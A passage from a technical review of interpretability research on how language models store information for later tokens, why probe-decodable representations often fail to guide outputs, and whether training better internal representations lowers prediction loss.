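The marks and the second layer, which reads them, are useless without each other, like the extra coordinate and the retrained readout in the XOR example. Myopic training removes the marks, which also keeps the second layer from learning to use them. The rise in loss is therefore the effect of losing both, and no part of it can be attributed to the encoding alone. The same applies to Othello, where the myopic network encoded the board less accurately and also predicted moves less well.

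Where the gradient is blocked may add to the effect. Attention heads read earlier positions through vectors called keys and values, which the network computes from the activations there. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking the gradient after this step, so the weights that produce the keys and values get no training signal from the later tokens that use them. This could make the network worse at reading earlier positions, even when the right information is available there. In Wu and colleagues' version, those weights do learn from later losses, and the effect on language models was much smaller.

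### Loss on this token and loss on the whole sequence

Representing a fact that is irrelevant to the next token cannot lower the loss at the current position, and may raise it slightly by taking up capacity that the next prediction could have used. Training minimises the average loss over the sequence, and representing the fact lowers that average only if it reduces the total loss at later positions by more than it raises the loss at the current one. A representation can therefore lower prediction loss over the whole sequence without lowering it at the position where the representation occurs.

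Wu and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off in models with the same architecture as the 124-million-weight version of the language model GPT-2.

| Training | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Myopic, but reading past activations from the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The third model uses the ordinary model's preparation for later tokens but does none itself. Its loss is 0.02 nats lower than the ordinary model's, and this difference is an estimate of how much preparing for later tokens worsens prediction of the current one. The fully myopic model has no such preparation to use, and its loss is 0.12 nats higher than the ordinary model's. It predicted better than the ordinary model at the start of a text, where there is little earlier text to use, but did worse as the text went on.

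Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, tried to keep storing information and predicting the next token from interfering with each other by giving them separate activations. Their transformer processes each token in two steps. The first stores information for later positions, and the second makes the prediction, after which the network soon discards the second step's activations. At sizes from 53 million to 1.7 billion weights, these models had losses 0.042 to 0.068 nats lower than standard transformers trained on the same text. Part of the gain came from the extra computation, since a control model with the same two steps, but with both jobs in the second, closed between half and about 70% of the gap. The remaining difference of about 0.02 nats at every size is better evidence that the two jobs interfere with each other.

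### The breadcrumbs hypothesis

Activations can be useful at later positions even if the network didn't compute them for that purpose, because the features that best predict the next token may also be the ones that later predictions need. Wu and colleagues call this the breadcrumbs hypothesis. If a story is about a dog, for example, encoding the subject helps predict both the next word and words several sentences later.

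Their GPT-2 results mostly support it. Access to earlier positions lowered the loss by 2.05 nats under ordinary training and by 1.93 under myopic training. The myopic model therefore got about 94% of the benefit, although training had never shaped its activations for later use. In another family of models, Pythia, the gap between myopic and ordinary training widened as the models grew from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, so pre-caching became more important with size. The Pythia models had already been pretrained in the ordinary way, so this comparison covers only further training.

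Rofin and colleagues found support for breadcrumbs in Gemma 2, a language model from Google. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of separate features. They erased one feature at a time at a single position and compared the effect on later tokens with the effect on the next token. Features with an unusually high or low ratio between the two effects were more likely to concern code or formal structure. They also trained linear maps to predict tokens several places ahead from the activations. These maps relied less on features with mostly delayed effects than on features with immediate ones, so the ability to read future tokens from a network's activations is weak evidence of pre-caching.

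How much a network prepares for later tokens also depends on its task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that in models trained on sequences from a formal grammar, the computation before the first output carried information mainly about the next few tokens. On a task that required more planning, it also carried considerable information about tokens further ahead.

Wu and colleagues built a task in which the features useful for the current prediction are not enough for later ones. At each position the network receives a random number x. The correct output is usually x itself, but sometimes it is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. The sine of the current number is never part of the current answer. Linear probes still found it after the first layer of ordinary two-layer transformers, which suggests that each position computes one sine and later positions add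 up the stored values. A myopic network, in which each position is optimized only for its own prediction, has to compute ten sines at once from the raw numbers. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. Ordinary networks had errors between 0.003 and 0.096, and myopic ones between 0.97 and 1.26. The ordinary networks encoded the sines even when the sum was the correct output only 1% of the time, so that about 90% of the stored values were never needed. Both kinds of network had access to the same numbers, but the ordinary ones did better because they spread the computation over earlier positions and learned to use the results.

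## Information that can be read from a network but does not guide its output

Storing a fact for later positions lowers the loss only if those positions use it. Language models sometimes encode a fact clearly enough for a linear probe to recover it, yet answer as if they lacked it. Lepori and colleagues call such a representation inert in that context. At least four explanations are possible, and each predicts different experimental results.

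| Reason | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Later layers do not read the place or form in which the network encodes the fact | The fact stays decodable, but erasing it hardly changes the output |
| Another signal outweighs the fact | Errors follow a consistent wrong rule, and removing the other signal corrects them |
| The fact fades before the moment of use | Probes recover it earlier in the text, but less well where the network needs it |
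| The probe found a by-product | An untrained network gives a similar probe score, or the network gets its answer by another route |

More than one reason can apply to the same failure.

### Walks over grids of words

Lepori and colleagues studied facts that a model can learn only from its prompt. They assigned 16 or 25 common, unrelated words to the cells of a square grid and generated a random walk between neighbouring cells. The model received only the list of words along the walk. The researchers used many different random assignments, so the model could not know the layout from its training. They also arranged words along a line and gave the model a prompt listing random pairs of neighbours.

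They tested four models with downloadable weights: three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, and OLMo 2 13B. For each word, they averaged the activations at one layer over its recent occurrences. They then used two measures to check whether these averages were arranged like the grid. If hᵢ is the average for word i, the first measure, normalised Dirichlet energy, is:

energy = (sum of |hᵢ − hⱼ|² over neighbouring words) / (sum of |hᵢ − hⱼ|² over all pairs)

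The energy falls as neighbours move closer together relative to other pairs. The second measure, distance correlation, compares the distance between two words' activations with the number of steps between them on the grid. As the walks grew longer, the energy generally fell and the correlation rose, as Park and colleagues had found in 2025.

The researchers then tested next-word prediction in two conditions. In one, the walk formed the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and a few formatting tokens separated it from the model's answer. Any neighbour of the last word counted as correct. The models reliably gave a valid word when they continued the walk directly but struggled after the short delay, even with walks of 1,500 words. Yet both measures of geometry were about equal in the two conditions, and slightly better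 in the delayed one. The difference in accuracy therefore did not come from a worse encoding of the grid during the walk.

In a second task, the models had to infer a rule, such as "two cells down", and apply it to the grid. After the walk, the prompt gave pairs of words that followed the rule, then the first word of a new pair for the model to complete. On the 4 × 4 grid, models reached about 40% accuracy for both one-step and two-step rules. The one-step result is weak, because picking a random neighbour from the walk would score 33%. When the prompt instead stated the coordinates of every word, some models passed 75%. These models could therefore often infer the rule from the examples, and much of the difficulty lay in applying it to a layout that they had to learn from a walk.

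Lepori and colleagues also tested four models released in 2025 that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Several did much better than the smaller models on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Most could still predict the next word of a walk, and the two Gemini models applied the rules almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid. Hints about the grid's size and the kind of rule raised accuracy, but not to 100%.

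These models may have failed because they never encoded the layout, or because they encoded it but did not use it. The researchers could not inspect the models' activations to find out which. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, the Gemini models often but not always mentioned a grid of the right size. The results do not show how well models released since 2025 would do.

### Is the grid a by-product of copying?

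A model can continue a random walk without knowing the layout. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, the two words are neighbours, so "bird" is a valid prediction the next time "apple" appears. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, attributes the models' success to a known circuit that copies in this way. Previous-token heads carry information about each word to the next position, and induction heads use this to find the words that followed earlier occurrences of the current one.

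Arditi tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which normally gives about 90% of its probability to valid next words. Silencing the 32 strongest induction heads cut that share to about 40% but left the grid geometry visible. Silencing the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut it to about 30% and disrupted the geometry. Silencing 32 random heads left the share at about 85%.

The previous-token heads could produce the geometry as a side effect. The word before "apple" in a walk is always one of its neighbours, so these heads mix each word's activations with those of its neighbours. Arditi imitated this by giving each of 16 words a random vector e and mixing once:

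new eᵢ = eᵢ + average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of word i

A plot of the two directions in which the new vectors varied most showed a clear 4 × 4 grid.

If the geometry is only a by-product, the failures in the other tasks are easy to explain. Copying works when the model continues the walk directly. After a delay, the current token is a formatting mark that never appeared in the walk, so the copying circuit has no earlier occurrence to copy from. The circuit also can't find a word two cells away, because the walk never places such words side by side. Arditi acknowledges that this account does not explain why the grid becomes visible only late in the walk, even though previous-token heads are active from the start.

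There is also evidence that the model uses the geometry to some extent. Ransome (2026, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*) erased three directions that contained most of the grid geometry. The probability the model assigned to valid next words fell from 89% to 70%, while erasing three random directions had no effect. With 32 copying heads already silenced, erasing the grid directions lowered this probability from 28% to 20%, close to the chance level of 19%. But the words also differ most along the erased directions, so erasing them may have made the words themselves harder to distinguish, which the comparison with random directions does not control for.

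In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) compared walks on a grid with walks around a ring. They took the activations at the last position of a grid walk and inserted them into a ring walk that ended on the same word. In late layers, this transferred almost all of the model's preference for grid neighbours. However, these activations may already contain words that the model retrieved by copying from earlier in the grid walk, so the result is weak evidence that the model uses the layout.

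Their steering test is stronger because it used one direction for all words, the average difference between activations on grids and rings. Adding this direction moved predictions about 45% of the way towards the grid, while random directions and directions from shuffled labels had almost no effect. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the overall structure both contribute. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) also reports that a model learned a hidden grid when each cell could produce any of four words. The paper's tests included transitions that had not occurred in the context, which a model could not predict by copying pairs of words.

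These results count against the idea that the layout is only a by-product in next-word prediction, though copying appears to account for most of the model's accuracy. In the rule task, measurements by Lepori and colleagues support the explanation that the layout faded. The model's representations of the same words reflected the grid less accurately in the rule examples than in the walk, so the layout was weaker where the model needed it to infer the rule.

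### Counting repeated words

In other failures, the model consistently gives a particular wrong answer. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small language models how many times "apple" appeared in a list that contained it ten times. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8, and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. The 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5 answered correctly. Yet linear probes recovered the count from all five models. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probes explained more than 99% of the variance at every layer after the initial embedding.

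Venkatesh located the errors by applying each model's final readout to its intermediate activations, a method called the logit lens. In the three models that failed, the wrong answer became fixed at 85% to 93% of the network's depth, where an MLP block wrote it into the residual stream. In Llama 3.2 1B, 10 was still among the top five numbers at that depth, but 8 ranked above it. The error also depended on the input format. Llama 3.2 3B counted correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words, and Llama 3.2 1B correctly counted ten repetitions of the digit 1.

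This pattern suggests that a learned response to lists of repeated words outweighs the count. An intervention in Llama 3.2 3B supports this explanation. When Venkatesh replaced the MLP block's output with its average on lists of different words, the model's answers were correct or wrong by one for all six list lengths tested.

The evidence from Llama 3.2 1B is weaker. With the block removed, the model still answered 8 for lists of 9, 10 or 11 words, but its answer for longer lists changed from 8 to 16. Before the block, the logit lens showed 12 as the leading number whether the list had 7 words or 15. The probe could recover the count, but the model's own readout could not, at least at that layer. In this model, the count may be in a form that later layers do not use, rather than a correct answer that the block overwrites.

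The probes may have recovered the length of the prompt rather than a count of the word "apple", because each additional "apple" also made the prompt one token longer. Venkatesh also used only 13 prompts of this kind and did not test an untrained network.

### A grammatical shortcut

A study of grammar gives clearer evidence of a competing rule. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary should leave, but in "John promised Mary to leave", John should. Choosing the noun nearest to "leave" gives the right answer only in the first sentence. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, tested seven models on 48 such items in English, Chinese and German.

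The largest gap was in the instruction-trained version of Qwen3 0.6B. On questions about "promised" sentences, it scored 25%, while the best linear probe scored 90%. Guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%, so the model's much lower score suggests it was following the nearest-noun rule. The much larger Qwen3 14B showed the same pattern when it had to choose the correct paraphrase. It scored 96% on "told" sentences but 58% on "promised" ones, although probes scored 100% on both.

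Lu and colleagues argue that late layers do not erase the information, because the probes remain accurate there. This is evidence that the information persists at the probed positions, which are the two nouns and the verb "leave", but it could still fail to reach the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The accuracy figures are also rough, since there were only 24 "promised" items and the researchers reported the best probe from many combinations of layers and positions.

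### Relations between shapes

Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, compared eight language models with untrained copies on text descriptions of engineering drawings. The descriptions listed shapes and their numerical parameters but not the constraints between shapes. Probes were tested on identifying the relation between two shapes, such as parallel or tangent, from eight options, and on classifying whether a whole drawing had too few constraints, the right number or too many. The scores below are averages across the categories, with a maximum of 1.

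| Test | Trained models | Untrained models | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the relation between two shapes | 0.68–0.72 | 0.48–0.55 | 0.125 |
| Probe for the status of the whole drawing | 0.72–0.74 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.333 |
| The model's own answer about two shapes | 0.03–0.34 | Not tested | 0.125 |

The probe for the whole drawing did barely better on trained models than on untrained ones, so most of its success comes from information that was already easy to extract from the input. Training made a larger difference for relations between shapes, so the information available with random weights can't fully explain the gap between those probes' results and the models' own answers.

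The models' preferences for particular answers explain part of the gap between their performance and the probes'. Mistral 7B chose "coincident" 99.8% of the time. The researchers measured each model's preferences with prompts that contained no drawing and adjusted its answer scores to compensate. The models' results were then between 0.14 and 0.38, still far below the probes'. Steering also failed to change answers reliably. Adding a direction for "parallel" changed the answer to "parallel" in at most 7% of cases, no more reliably than random directions did.

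The comparison favours the probes, however, because they learned from many labelled examples while the models answered without any. Liang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned three models on 400 labelled pairs of shapes, and the models' scores rose from 0.09–0.14 to 0.64–0.70. Probes trained on the same 400 pairs, with the models unchanged, scored 0.61–0.63. Classifiers that received only numerical features of the drawings scored at most 0.48, so the relations were easier to learn from a few examples with the original activations than with those features. But fine-tuning can change both how a model encodes the relations and how it reads them, so the higher scores do not show that the models began to use a representation they already had.

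### A readable signal and risk choices

People tend to take more risk after a loss on a bet that is still open (a "paper" loss) than after a loss they have settled (a "realized" loss), which economists call the realization effect. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested whether Gemma 3 4B represents the difference between paper and realized outcomes, and whether this affects its choices. From 756 pairs of prompts, they calculated the average difference in the model's layer 18 activations between the two cases. In sets of new prompt pairs, the realized version scored higher along this direction 75% to 93% of the time.

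The model then chose a wager of up to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. Within matched pairs, the signal's strength had almost no correlation with the difference in wagers (0.07) or in risk levels (0.00). Walsh and Barkett also steered the model along the direction on 648 prompts. The median change in both choices was zero at every steering strength, and the average wager rose slightly whichever way they steered.

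They think stronger influences, such as default numbers and habits of following instructions, most likely outweigh the signal, but they did not test this by removing those influences. They also steered at only one layer and at the final token. In a less rigorous check, they asked the model whether the outcome was paper or realized. Steering towards "realized" raised the share of that answer from 14% to 20%, and steering the other way lowered it to 12%. The direction therefore had little influence even on a question about the fact itself, and the model may use another representation of that fact.

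The task also has no correct wager, so ignoring whether a loss is settled makes a model's prediction worse only if the model is meant to predict what people would do. The experiment shows that a signal can be readable and have no detected influence on a choice, but it does not show that the signal failed to lower the prediction loss.

Steering can also fail when a model answers well. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested six sizes of the Pythia language model at eight stages of training. Linear probes could identify the target fact almost perfectly by step 1,000. Yet steering along the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, including every model at the end of training. By then, the largest model's output scored 0.91 at distinguishing the correct answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model must therefore have been using relevant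 information in a form that this steering did not affect.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to divide a probe for true and false statements into features, then compares these with the features that affect the model's answers. Removing features chosen partly by how active they were changed 17.6% of answers, nearly three times as many as removing the features that best matched the probe's direction. A probe can thus rely heavily on features that have little effect on the output, even when other features related to the same fact do affect it.

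### Getting a model to use the grid

An extension of the word-grid task provides the clearest evidence that an unused representation can become useful. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) placed up to 32 worked examples before the final question. Each example had its own walk and solved rule problems, and its words were assigned to different cells, so the answers could not be copied from one example to the next. Accuracy improved in nine models from seven families.

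In the three sizes of Qwen3 that the researchers examined most closely, the examples did not make the final grid easier to decode. Probes that predicted which words were neighbours did about equally well with and without the examples, and the Dirichlet energy during the walk hardly changed. However, the examples changed which directions in the activations encoded the grid, so probes trained on prompts with examples failed on prompts without them. The examples also increased the harm from erasing the grid, relative to erasing random directions.

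This supports the explanation that later layers did not read the grid well in its original form. But the examples also changed how the models processed the rest of the prompt. In Qwen3 4B, attention at the final position shifted from the rule problems towards the walk, and the words in those problems reflected the grid more closely. The second change suggests that the layout faded less before the model needed it. The experiment does not separate these effects from the change in direction. Matsutani and colleagues also note that some of the improvement came from shortcuts, such as eliminating unlikely answers.

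Without the worked examples, the models encoded the grid about as well as with them but predicted less accurately. Encoding a fact is therefore not enough to improve prediction in a given context. The encoding can still help, since erasing the grid harmed the models' predictions more once the prompt had shown them how to use it.

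## Whether training better representations lowers prediction loss

Worked examples in a prompt can change both how a model encodes a word grid and how it uses that encoding, so they do not separate the two effects. Researchers can test the encoding more directly by training a network towards a better representation and checking whether its output improves. Most researchers who have tried this measured something other than prediction loss, such as accuracy or an agent's task completion rate.

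Prediction loss, accuracy and an agent's success can change separately. Suppose a model is choosing between two answers. If the probability of the right one rises from 45% to 55%, the model's answer changes from wrong to right, but the loss falls by only 0.20 nats. If the probability then rises from 55% to 99%, the loss falls by another 0.59 nats and accuracy stays the same. An agent's success also depends on how it chooses actions, so it is less closely tied to prediction loss than accuracy is.

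### Training the shape of a representation

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, improved a language model's answers by training only its internal activations. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?" If January is 1, June is 6, and 6 + 4 = 10, which is October. For nine months after June, the sum is 15, and the model has to subtract 12 to get March. The 1,074 questions included offsets of up to 95 months. The model was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but its accuracy on the whole set was 36.3%.

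Feucht and colleagues had already found that the model solves these questions with ordinary base-ten addition and encodes the numbers as points on circles. On a circle with period T, the ideal position of the number v is:

(cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T))

On the circle with period 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 fall on the same point, so a number's position gives its last digit. On the circle with period 2, the position shows whether the number is odd or even. The model's actual activations are scattered around these ideal positions.

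Todd and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights to the MLP in layer 4 and left all the original weights fixed. Their training objective used only the activations at layer 18, near where the model computes the sum, and not the model's answers. One term pulled the average activation for each starting month and each offset towards the correct point on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. A second term controlled how widely individual activations spread around each average. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model in the ordinary way, by training it to give the correct month. Both methods trained only on questions with sums up to 24.

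| Sum of month and offset | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Circle training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–24 (training range) | 79.0% | 100.0% | 96.8% |
| 25–48 | 22.9% | 78.0% | 66.9% |
| 49–96 | 27.4% | 58.6% | 67.9% |
| All questions | 36.3% | 71.9% | 73.3% |

The two methods did about equally well overall. The figures come from the best of many configurations of each method, and the result for circle training varied by about 4 points between runs. When the researchers instead chose the configurations by accuracy on sums from 25 to 36, both methods reached 62.8%.

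Circle training worked only with suitable targets. Placing the ideal circles in random directions reduced accuracy to 28.4%, and shuffling which number belonged at which point reduced it to 10.2%. The exact shape mattered less. Accuracy reached 60.5% with evenly spaced points on a line, and 61.9% with the model's own uneven points moved further apart. The circle with period 2 alone reached about 63%. It encodes only whether a number is odd or even, which cannot identify a month, so most of the gain must come from wider changes that training causes in the network.

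These figures are all accuracies, and the study does not report prediction loss for the month questions. On ordinary web text and Wikipedia articles, circle training did not change the loss, to the precision reported.

### Pasting the circles into the original model

If cleaner circles caused the improvement, copying them into the original model should reproduce it. For each question, Todd and colleagues took the trained model's activations at layer 18 and copied only the part that lay on the supervised circles into the original model. Accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. The circles had also become sharper in the model with ordinary fine-tuning, but copying those did no better.

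The researchers then looked for the directions in which the trained and original activations differed most. Pasting the top 16 gave 68.9%, which recovered about 88% of the gain from circle training. Pasting the top 64 gave 73.0%, while pasting 64 random directions gave 37.2%.

These 16 directions mostly represented the sum. When the researchers replaced each question's values along them with the average for all questions with the same sum, accuracy was still 60.5%. Averaging over questions with the same offset or the same starting month instead lowered accuracy to about 22% and 21%, respectively, both below the original model's score. Training on cleaner circles for the two numbers therefore gave the model a cleaner representation of their sum, in directions the objective did not target.

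Training changed no weights after layer 4, and the original later layers produced correct answers as soon as they received the right activations. This is evidence against the idea that the transfer failed because the readout had to change along with the circles.

A comparison with full fine-tuning also suggests that most of the errors arose before the readout. Retraining all the weights in layers 0 to 15 to give correct answers raised accuracy to 62.7%, compared with 49.8% for layers 16 to 31. Retraining only the later layers could produce 100% accuracy on sums up to 24, the training range, but this did not generalize well to larger sums. That 100% doesn't show that the sum was already available at layer 16, because the later layers can also read the question's earlier tokens and recompute it.

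Another explanation is that the model does not use the circles that the probes found. The directions from which a probe best decodes a number may differ from those that later layers use, as Sakata and colleagues found for facts about places. A third explanation is that the circles were pasted in too late. They encoded the starting month and the offset, which the model may already have added by layer 18, and cleaning up the two numbers after the addition would not correct the sum. Training avoids this problem because it changes layer 4, so every layer from there to layer 18 can work with cleaner inputs. Pasting the circles at several earlier layers could help distinguish these two explanations.

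### Counting the characters in a line

Todd and colleagues repeated the experiment on text wrapped to a fixed width. The model has to infer the width from earlier lines and predict a line break when the next word will not fit, so it needs to track how many characters the current line contains. In layer 5, the average activations for different counts lie roughly along a helix, a spring-shaped curve. The researchers trained small additions to layers 0 to 5 to bring the activations closer to an ideal helix, again without training the output.

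| Model | Mean error (characters) | Fit to the ideal helix (R²) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 | 7.75 |
| Helix training | 7.3 | 0.93 | 7.94 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.6 | 0.73 | 7.80 |

The error is how far the model's first predicted line break falls from the correct position. Helix training nearly halved this error, and when the model had five or more earlier lines to learn from, the remaining error was within about 0.4 characters of the error after ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the error more than helix training did but hardly improved the helix, so the quality of the helix does not determine how well the model places line breaks.

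Helix training improved line breaking but raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.75 to 7.94. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss increased by about 0.02 nats, making general prediction slightly worse.

Pasting the trained helix into the original model again recovered little of the improvement, lowering the error from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. Replacing all of the activations at layer 5 necessarily gave the full improvement, because training had changed nothing after that layer. If layer 5 is treated as the boundary between the representation and the readout, the whole gain comes from the changed representation. But most of that gain lies outside the three directions that the researchers trained. It was also spread more widely than in the month task, and even 1,024 of the 4,096 possible directions recovered only 68% of it.

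There is also evidence that the probes missed the directions the model relies on most. When the researchers removed the three directions in which the average activations for different counts varied most, the original model's error at a width of 150 rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing the directions the probes found had little effect at widths up to 150. Yet training toward an ideal helix worked better in the probes' directions, reducing the error to 7.3 characters, compared with 13.2 in the directions the model depended on. A representation can therefore be a useful training target even if the model makes little use of it.

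### Adding the true state to the training data

In earlier work, Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues gave transformers some information about the board state while training them to predict chess moves, which improved the models when the training set was small. With enough games, models trained on moves alone also learned to track the pieces and predict legal moves with high accuracy.

In *Language Modeling with Latent Situations*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2022) fine-tuned BART, a small language model, on 1,000 examples from a text adventure in which a player searches a house for an object. They also trained a second output network to describe the current situation from the same internal representation that the model used to continue the game. They then measured how often the model's next action was possible in the game.

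When the model was trained on text alone, 79.4% of its actions were possible. Adding descriptions of the situation to half the training examples raised this to 80.5%, and adding them to all the examples raised it to 81.5%. These differences are small compared with the standard errors of about 2 points. The best version reached 83.4% by inferring the missing descriptions from what happened next in the game. Training on 10,000 examples of text alone gave about the same result, 83.6%.

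The choice of facts affected the result. Training on the full state of the house gave 78.0%, slightly below the score for text alone. The version that reached 81.5% used only facts that the player had already learned and that affected the possible next actions. A model cannot infer the contents of a room that the text has not yet described, and facts that do not affect the next action do not immediately help predict it.

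On a second task, judging whether short stories were physically plausible, adding descriptions to half the examples raised accuracy from 36.5% to 43.6%. Adding them to the rest brought no further improvement. Prediction loss was not reported for either experiment.

### A simulator in which the loss itself fell

The clearest case of a fall in prediction loss comes from Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*. The experiment used a version of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to fly between pipes. A recurrent network received the distances to nearby obstacles, compressed to eight numbers, and predicted the next set of eight and whether the game would end. Linear probes on its hidden state also had to recover the bird's height, vertical speed and angle. Training minimised:

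total loss = prediction loss + λ × probe error

With λ at zero, the network trains only to predict. Prediction loss fell on both training and test games as λ increased to 64, the highest value for which Zahorodnii reports results, even though a larger λ gives more weight to a different objective. Each setting used 20 random starting points. The improvement was roughly the same as from doubling the size of the network.

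This comparison of losses is fair because Zahorodnii first trained and froze the network that compresses the observations, so every version had to predict the same targets. The probes also made other features easier to decode, including some outside the training objective.

The state objective also made training more stable. Among networks with 256 hidden units, 62.5% of those trained with the objective finished training without their losses diverging, compared with 10% of those trained only to predict. Some of the lower loss may therefore come from easier optimisation rather than from having the bird's position available in the hidden state. The study did not include a comparison with probes for irrelevant or shuffled quantities, which would help separate these effects.

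### Predicting the next internal state

Outside games and simulators, the true state is rarely available as a training target. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* describes a method that does not need it. During training, a small extra network predicts the transformer's final-layer activations at each position from the activations at the previous position and the token at the current one. The transformer is also trained to reduce the extra network's errors, so it learns to produce activations that are easier to predict from these inputs. After training, the transformer can generate text without the extra network, though the researchers also use it to speed up generation by drafting several tokens ahead.

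If the transformer predicted every token perfectly and the extra network predicted every transition perfectly, the activations would be belief states. One could then read the next token's probabilities from the activations, choose a token, compute the next activations, and repeat until the sequence ends. Next-token training alone does not guarantee that the activations are belief states.

One test of the method used Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 90, 8, 20 and 50 can make 24, because 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. An ordinary transformer solved 33.1% of the puzzles. Next-latent training raised this to 54.8% when the extra network predicted one step ahead and to 58.7% when it predicted eight. But training the transformer to predict eight future tokens directly, with no objective for its internal states, gave 57.3%.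 Training a model to predict far enough ahead can therefore produce most of the improvement without such an objective.

Next-token loss did not improve in the same way. On simple children's stories, linear probes predicted the next token about equally well from the activations of next-latent and ordinary models, but predicted later tokens better from those of the next-latent models. The researchers also trained models with 1.3 billion weights on educational web pages. On similar text, next-latent training raised perplexity from 10.52 to 10.83 with one-step prediction and to 10.88 with two-step prediction, an increase in loss of about 0.03 nats. Loss was also slightly higher on Wikipedia text. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, loss fell by 0.02 nats with one-step prediction and 0.13 nats with two-step prediction.

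This pattern fits the earlier evidence that preparing for later tokens can compete with predicting the next one. The objective made the activations more informative about tokens far ahead, which helped on puzzles where an early mistake cannot be undone, but it did not improve average next-token prediction on ordinary text.

Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, also found a limited effect when they combined next-latent prediction with a different form of attention in small models trained on 10 million words. The change in architecture affected grammar test scores more than the training objective did. Next-latent training still had a significant effect, and models trained with it gave a better account of how people read.

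### Where ordinary training misses the state

Adding a state objective should help most when a network does not learn the state by itself. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*. Their system turns each video frame into a vector and learns to predict the next vector from the current one and an action. To plan, it searches for actions that should bring the vector close to that of a goal image. In one task, it must move a red ball to a target while a white ball bounces around the scene.

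The standard system's vectors encoded the position of the white ball but almost nothing about the position of the red one. Distances between vectors had a correlation of −0.01 with distances between the red ball's positions. Training the vectors to encode the positions of both balls raised this correlation to 0.43, and planning success rose from 1.1% to 92.4%. The representation was bound to affect planning here, because the planner measures its progress by the distance between vectors. If the vectors don't encode the red ball's position, the planner cannot detect whether it has reached the target.

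Success also rose on two robotics tasks, from 84.8% to 89.6% and from 66.4% to 70.0%, although the correlation with object positions stayed close to zero. The extra objective must have helped in some other way, unless the positions were encoded in a form that this correlation does not detect. Zhu and colleagues also report lower prediction error in the vector space, but this is weak evidence of better prediction because training changes both the predictions and their target vectors.

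In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) compared tasks in which an agent learns the state from ordinary training with tasks in which it does not. An agent and a random process add digits to a binary number, taking turns in no fixed order. The agent earns a reward if the final number is divisible by k. It sees every digit but not the running remainder, which is the state it needs to track. One version of the agent also had a state objective, which trained it to predict the true remainder.

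The table gives reward as a share of the best achievable. Its third column compares how much better than guessing the probes predict the remainder in the ordinary agent and in the agent trained with the state objective.

| Divisor k | Reward, ordinary training | State found by ordinary training, relative to state objective | Change in reward with state objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 83% | −0.01 |
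| 3 | 0.94 | 99% | +0.03 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 52% | +0.26 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 61% | +0.36 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 55% | +0.25 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 31% | +0.43 |

For divisors 2 and 3, the network already represented most of the state after ordinary training, and the extra objective added almost nothing. For the larger divisors, the extra objective raised reward by 0.25 to 0.43. These results measure reward, not prediction loss, but the same reasoning applies to prediction. A network such as Othello-GPT, whose board representation is already accurate and whose loss is near the minimum, would gain little from further training on the board.

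The agents also used the state they had learned. In seven agents trained with a state objective, Allchin edited the activations to encode a different state. This changed the agent's preferred action to the expected one in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with at most 21% for random edits of the same size. Results were less consistent for agents trained without the objective. On a task that required the sequence to end in 1000, probes recovered the state well, but the agent earned only 41% of the best possible reward. On a similar task, editing the encoded state had a clear effect in three of the five agents tested and no more effect than random edits in the other two.

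### An added objective also trains the circuits

All of these methods have the same weakness as evidence about representations. A state objective changes activations only by changing the weights that produce them, and those weights also produce activations that the objective does not measure. In the month task, the most useful change was in the representation of the sum, although the objective covered only the two numbers being added.

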